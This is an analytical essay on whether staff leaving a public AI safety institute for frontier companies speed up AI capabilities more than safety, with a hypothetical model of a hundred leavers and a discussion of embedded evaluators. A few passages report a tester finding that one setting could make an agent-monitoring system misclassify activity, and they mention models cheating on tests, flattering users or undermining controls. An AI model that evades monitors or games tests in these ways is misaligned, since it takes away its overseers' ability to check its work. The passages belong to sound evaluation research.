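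Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Mechanize, Inc*, promised simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data to let AI automate the whole economy. They put the potential market at about $60 trillion a year, the total pay of the world's workers. Agents would practise using a computer, coordinating with others and coping with interruptions, and the company would evaluate their progress with tests it produced itself. The company would start with software development, according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*.

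The announcement drew angry reactions. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) quoted Holly Elmore, head of the campaign group PauseAI US, calling Besiroglu a traitor to the cause of keeping the world safe from powerful AI. Another critic thought the announcement all but confirmed that Epoch's research had been feeding into capability work at frontier companies. That complaint would apply even if nobody had left Epoch, because companies can use published research on AI progress to plan their own work.

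The founders answered that automation would make people much richer. Besiroglu said wages could rise because people would be more valuable in the jobs AI could not do, and even if wages fell, people would still have other income, such as rents, dividends and government welfare. Someone who owns little and lives in a country with a weak welfare system would have little of this other income. The founders' answer also does not address the fear that people could lose control of AI altogether.

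In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published in November 2025, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complained that AI safety researchers had no single agreed argument to answer. They chose to respond to a recent book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and objected that the book offered too little evidence.

Mechanize's most relevant argument for former institute staff is that one company's choices hardly matter. Its essay *The future of AI is already written* argues that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone decides now, and that attempts to ban a technology "will only delay the inevitable". Drago replied in *Technocalvinism* that people can choose to advance some technologies faster than others, and accused the company of using inevitability as an excuse to join in.

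Even if Mechanize is right about the eventual outcome, its argument allows that the outcome could be delayed, and delay is much of what its critics want. The founders said in their announcement that they wanted to realise the benefits of automation as soon as possible, so they also think timing matters. They cannot consistently dismiss their work's effect on timing when critics raise it.

The founders' beliefs gave them a reason to make the move, and their skills made it easier. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *You Better Mechanize*, disagreed with them about the risks but concluded that founding the company made sense given what they believed. They thought that AI as capable as people was still fairly distant, that its problems would be easy to solve, and that faster development would not make those problems harder. Someone who took a large pay cut to work at UK AISI because they feared AI is much less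 likely to make the same choice. None of the people publicly known to have left the institute has taken a job advancing AI capabilities. But a tester could stop worrying about AI, and would then need little retraining to build environments.

### Which institute skills spill over most

Building automatically graded tests is probably the skill taught at public institutes that most speeds up AI development. Companies already pay for the same work, models can learn directly from the tests, and checking the graders can improve thousands of training tasks at once. A former evaluator who stays on a safety team might contribute to development only occasionally, when colleagues borrow a test or ask why a model is cheating. The effect would be much larger if a manager moved that person to the team that builds training environments.

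Elicitation comes next, because the techniques that put UK AISI's agents near the top of the GAIA ranking in 2024 can also improve a product without further training. Companies now build and sell their own agents, so they have probably learned much of what the institute knew then, and each former tester they hire adds less than in 2024.

The effect on AI development is hardest to judge for research on training models to behave as intended. RLHF changed the whole industry, but most research projects have no such effect. A former institute researcher with an unusually good idea could speed up AI more than any evaluator, while the typical one would probably do less. The effect also depends on the problem. A method that helps people check an AI system's work on difficult mathematics may also make the system better at mathematics, whereas training a model to stop flattering users may do little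 for its other abilities.

AI control has a smaller and less direct effect. A company with a monitor in place may let an agent work longer without human supervision, although the monitor does not make the agent better at writing software. The company could then sell more of its agents' work and use more agents in its own research. This effect might become substantial if companies came to need monitors before they would let agents build the next generation of models.

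Red-teaming safeguards probably improves capability even less. It can make a model easier to sell, but stronger safeguards do not help the model reason, and badly designed ones can make it refuse harmless requests.

Threat modelling and safety cases should have the smallest spillover. A colleague who reads a threat model could be inspired to build the ability it describes, which is the risk Ellen saw in studying dangerous abilities. A safety case doesn't add to what a model can do, though a convincing one might allow the company to release the model sooner, and a weak one gives managers a reason to wait.

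## What former staff add that would not have happened anyway

A public institute deserves credit or blame only for what would have gone differently without it. If OpenAI would have hired a researcher anyway, UK AISI changed at most what that person knew on arrival. But if the researcher would otherwise have stayed in a university physics department, UK AISI is partly responsible for everything they do at OpenAI.

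### Whether companies would have found these people anyway

AI safety organisations have plenty of junior applicants but too few experienced researchers. In late 2025, MATS Research, part of the MATS fellowship programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a shortage of senior people able to supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, so organisations hire people who need little supervision, and they trust the word of a colleague who has worked with the candidate more than a degree or a publication. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, a small survey of job advertisements, is consistent with this. Only 11 of its 69 safety roles stated a minimum amount of experience, but the median among those was four years, and Anthropic advertised about the same share of early-career jobs as the smaller organisations.

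Irving and Korbak had both worked at AI companies before they joined UK AISI and could very likely have found another company job without the institute's help, but a talented graduate who needed two years of supervision might not have. The institute therefore probably adds most through people it hires early in their careers, who leave with experience and a reference from someone the companies know. Some of this gain would have happened anyway, though, because the institute and the companies draw on the same small pool of mentors. If Irving had stayed in industry, he might have trained juniors there.

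Companies also have other ways to staff safety work. MATS Research's interviewees distinguished researchers, who try out new safety methods, from engineers, who build those methods into products without making the products worse. Companies mostly fill the engineering jobs from their own staff. Outsiders have a better chance at the research jobs, especially if they know how to evaluate language models, a skill that institutes teach. When Anthropic moved more than 100 people from building models to safety work in November 2026, it needed no outside recruits. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) considers IT consultancies as another source, some of which employ hundreds of thousands of people.

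A company's budget can limit its hiring more than the supply of recruits does. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that research of every kind made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in March 2026, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. One advertisement can lead to ten hires or none, so these shares are only a rough guide to priorities. MATS Research also heard that headcount limits had stopped some larger organisations from growing. If a safety team has a fixed number of posts, a former institute researcher takes one that somebody else would have filled, and the company gains only the difference between the two candidates.

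Nobody appears to have measured how much of this hiring would have happened anyway. Christopher Clay's study of fellowship alumni, *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, estimated that around 80% still worked in AI safety, but Clay was still looking for help to work out what they would have done without the fellowships. MATS cautions that its alumni's accounts of how the programme helped them are personal impressions, not a controlled estimate.

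### A hypothetical hundred leavers

Without measurements, an invented example can at least show which unknowns matter. Suppose 100 people leave a public institute and 40 join frontier companies, 34 in safety roles and six in capability roles. If half of each group would have taken those roles without the institute, then the institute has added 17 safety researchers and three capability researchers to the companies.

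The safety researchers also speed up AI development a little, for instance when a colleague trains a model on one of their tests. If each of them does a fifth as much for capabilities as a full-time capability researcher, the total capability gain is

3 + (17 × 0.2) = 6.4 researchers

If the companies together employ 500 safety staff and 10,000 capability staff, safety work grows by 17/500, or 3.4%, and capability work by 6.4/10,000, or 0.064%. The difference is mostly because there are 20 capability workers for every safety worker, so one extra person increases safety work by a percentage 20 times as large. The two percentages would be equal only if each safety researcher advanced capabilities as much as about 20 capability researchers.

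The assumed figure of 500 safety staff is reasonable. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that companies' spending on safety roles looked like a rounding error beside their spending on more powerful systems. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports the underlying count, about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic's transfers since then would bring the total close to 500. But the total depends heavily on who counts as safety staff. Olson's figure includes about 200 people at OpenAI, whereas *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* found only 15 there, out of 604 technical safety staff in the whole field.

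The assumed 10,000 capability staff is probably too high for these four companies, since many of their 11,000 employees are salespeople, lawyers or managers. The table shows the results with 2,000 capability staff instead, and with some more pessimistic assumptions about the leavers.

| Change to the example | Safety researchers added | Capability researchers added, including spillover | Growth in safety work | Growth in capability work |
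|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 6.4 | 3.4% | 0.064% |
| 90% of safety recruits would have joined anyway, but no capability recruits | 3.4 | 6.7 | 0.68% | 0.067% |
| Half of the 34 safety recruits switch to capability work | 8.5 | 13.2 | 1.7% | 0.13% |
| Each safety researcher advances capabilities as much as a capability researcher | 17 | 20 | 3.4% | 0.20% |
| Companies have 2,000 capability staff | 17 | 6.4 | 3.4% | 0.32% |
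| All four changes together | 1.7 | 24.7 | 0.34% | 1.2% |

The four changes together make capability work grow by a larger percentage than safety work, though no single change does. The switch to capability work is the most worrying because it both reduces the safety gain and increases the capability gain. There is no sign that the known leavers have made this switch, but there are too few of them to rule it out.

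Fixed headcounts would make the institute's effect on both safety and capability work much smaller. If equally good candidates would otherwise have filled three-quarters of the posts, safety work would grow by 0.85% and capability work by 0.016%, so the safety percentage would still be about 53 times as large.

### Why the percentages are not a verdict

A 1% increase in safety work may do less good than a 1% increase in capability work does harm. In the basic example, safety work grows by 3.4% and capability work by 0.064%, so the two effects cancel out if each 1% of added capability work does about 53 times as much harm as each 1% of added safety work does good.

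To judge the harm, suppose powerful AI is five years away and progress is proportional to the number of capability researchers. An extra 0.064% of researchers would then bring powerful AI forward by a little over a day. The true figure may well be smaller, since progress also depends on computing power. In return, the world gets 17 more safety researchers for five years, which seems to outweigh the harm.

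The trade is good only if the companies use what the 17 researchers find. If managers ignore most warnings, 3.4% more safety staff might barely reduce the danger, and even a day's delay could help more. Remmelt Ellen, who believes safety research inside these companies does more harm than good, would reject the trade at any ratio.

Former staff also differ widely in how much they add, which an average doesn't show. One might have an idea as useful as RLHF, and another might find a flaw in time to stop a disastrous release. As AI agents do more of the research, headcount will become a worse measure of how much work gets done, because one person with a large computing budget may direct more research than a team without one.

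### The institute's own loss

Without the institute, the 100 leavers would never have worked there. Compared with that world, their departure is no loss, and whatever they did for the public before leaving is a gain. The institute loses 100 people only when we compare their leaving with their staying, and that comparison also changes the company figures. If they had stayed, none of the 40 who joined companies would have been there, so the companies gain all 34 safety researchers, and 12.8 capability researchers once spillover is included. Subtracting the institute's loss of 100 people from the 17 in the earlier example would be a mistake, because the 17 comes from the comparison with no institute.

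Suppose the 100 people leave an institute with 100 technical staff over five years, so it has to replace a fifth of its technical staff every year. If each post stays empty for six months and the new recruit then works at half speed for another six, the institute loses nine months of work per departure. That adds up to 75 years of work over the five years, the same as being 15 people short throughout.

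The 34 safety researchers would make up for the institute's loss in quantity of work if each spent at least two years and three months on safety at a company. The 60 leavers who went elsewhere might also do useful safety work. But a year of testing at a company is not a good substitute for a year at the institute, which tests several companies' models and can tell ministers what it finds. The loss would also be greater if the institute could not find replacements, or took them from a nonprofit that needed them just as much.

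### Spreading practice without changing employer

Some ways of improving company safety avoid this loss because nobody has to leave the institute. The cheapest is Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software, which any company can download to set up and score tests as the institute does. It is unclear how much the frontier companies rely on it, and it cannot replace an evaluator's judgement when a score looks wrong.

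Joint testing passes on more of that judgement. When the AI Security Institute and CAISI looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, the companies gave them tools and details that are not public. Company engineers can see how government testers approach a system, and the testers can use what they learn, within the limits of confidentiality, when they examine a rival's model. An evaluator who joined OpenAI could not go on to test Anthropic's models. Research agreements, such as the one the AI Security Institute recently expanded with Google DeepMind, also let staff work together without changing employers.

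Joint testing has usually come late in a model's development. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release, and their tests of GPT-5 covered subjects including hacking, deception and planning laboratory work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier. The danger from a model used inside a company also depends partly on the company's monitors and procedures, which testers cannot see if they have access only to the model.

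Companies have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their offices for this reason. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first trial, in March 2026, when one person from METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. Changing a single setting could make the system misclassify an agent's activity, so that a monitor was much less likely to check it. METR thought this flaw would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. That supports the case for working close to the models, but the evaluator did not have to become an Anthropic employee to find the flaw.

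The arrangements grew quickly in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) put its size at six people. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
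- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
- Goodfire will study the inside of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they had less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

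Embedded evaluators can publish their findings, which a company's employees usually cannot do without permission. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers that evidence was missing. At OpenAI, Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may say when OpenAI has refused.

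An evaluator paid by the company would hardly be independent, whatever access they had. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies not to own or govern the organisations that assess them, and not to make payment depend on the findings. A public institute would easily meet these conditions. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire are private organisations, so companies can evidently get this kind of help without a public institute.

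Embedding does not solve the shortage of people. Charnock and colleagues warn that few organisations are qualified to do it, and that those organisations may have to take staff away from testing models before release. They may also try to recruit from UK AISI. Someone who left the institute for METR could work inside Anthropic and keep an independent employer, but the institute would still have lost them. Charnock and colleagues also suggest making evaluators wait before they join a competitor of the company they assessed. They compare this with American banking, where some senior examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

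### Staffing choices that would change the balance

An institute can influence what its staff take with them by deciding what they learn. Building automatically graded tests is the skill that carries over most easily to capability work. UK AISI cannot stop building them, but it need not train every researcher to do so. If better training choices cut the spillover in the example from 0.2 to 0.1, the capability gain would fall from 6.4 researchers to 4.7. Persuading three of the six capability recruits to leave AI would reduce it slightly less, to 4.9.

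Companies also want some skills that carry little of this risk. The people MATS Research interviewed thought the most essential and hardest to find was research taste, the ability to choose promising questions and decide what to work on first. They expected demand for junior staff who mainly do technical tasks to fall within two to five years as AI takes over more of that work. They also wanted recruits to practise on large commercial codebases. An institute should be more careful about offering that, because it would prepare people for capability teams as well as safety teams. For policy jobs, the skill they found most lacking was knowledge of how government works combined with experience of working in it, which institute staff gain on the job.

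Contract length affects both what the public gets and how well the institute can plan. ARIA, the British research funding agency, deliberately limits the terms of its chief executive and programme directors. Its outgoing chief executive, Ilan Gur, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that turnover forces the agency to keep testing its assumptions, as a start-up does (*Oral evidence*, 2025). A testing institute has more to lose from turnover than a funder does, because much of an evaluator's skill is hard to write down. Renewable terms of three to five years would suit it better than terms of one or two, since a junior researcher may cost more than they contribute at first. Staggering the terms would also let people train their successors.

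A drawback of fixed terms is that testers know exactly when they will need another job. In the last six months of a contract, the institute could keep a tester from judging the companies they are applying to, for example by giving them training or open-source work instead. This would be easier at UK AISI than at CAISI, which may have nobody else to do the tests.

Making it easy for former staff to come back would reduce the institute's loss and give them somewhere to go if a company ignored them. LawAI, a legal research organisation, has proposed an American AI reserve corps for emergencies. Members would keep their ordinary jobs, get security clearance in advance, train together and join the government for short periods when needed. Former institute staff would be obvious candidates, since they already know how the government tests models.

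Current American rules make it hard to move from an AI company into government. According to LawAI, one of the main schemes for lending staff to the federal government excludes for-profit companies, and even the faster routes into government usually take three to six months. A top-level security clearance can take more than a year. People who hold shares in an AI company may face a conflict of interest, and few will sell them for a temporary post. Restrictions on later work also put people off, so a long waiting period meant to prevent favouritism could discourage people from returning. An institute could agree in advance which companies' models a returning researcher would not test, and for how long.

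Better records could replace some of the guesses in the example. An institute could ask recruits on their first day which other jobs they had been offered, before they have a reason to exaggerate or play down what the institute did for them. It could also track applicants who narrowly missed being hired. If 40% of its hires later joined frontier companies, compared with 20% of those applicants, that would suggest about half of the hires who joined would have done so anyway. The hires were presumably somewhat stronger candidates, so the true share might be higher. With only a few dozen people in each group, the institute would need several years of records before it could rely much on the difference.
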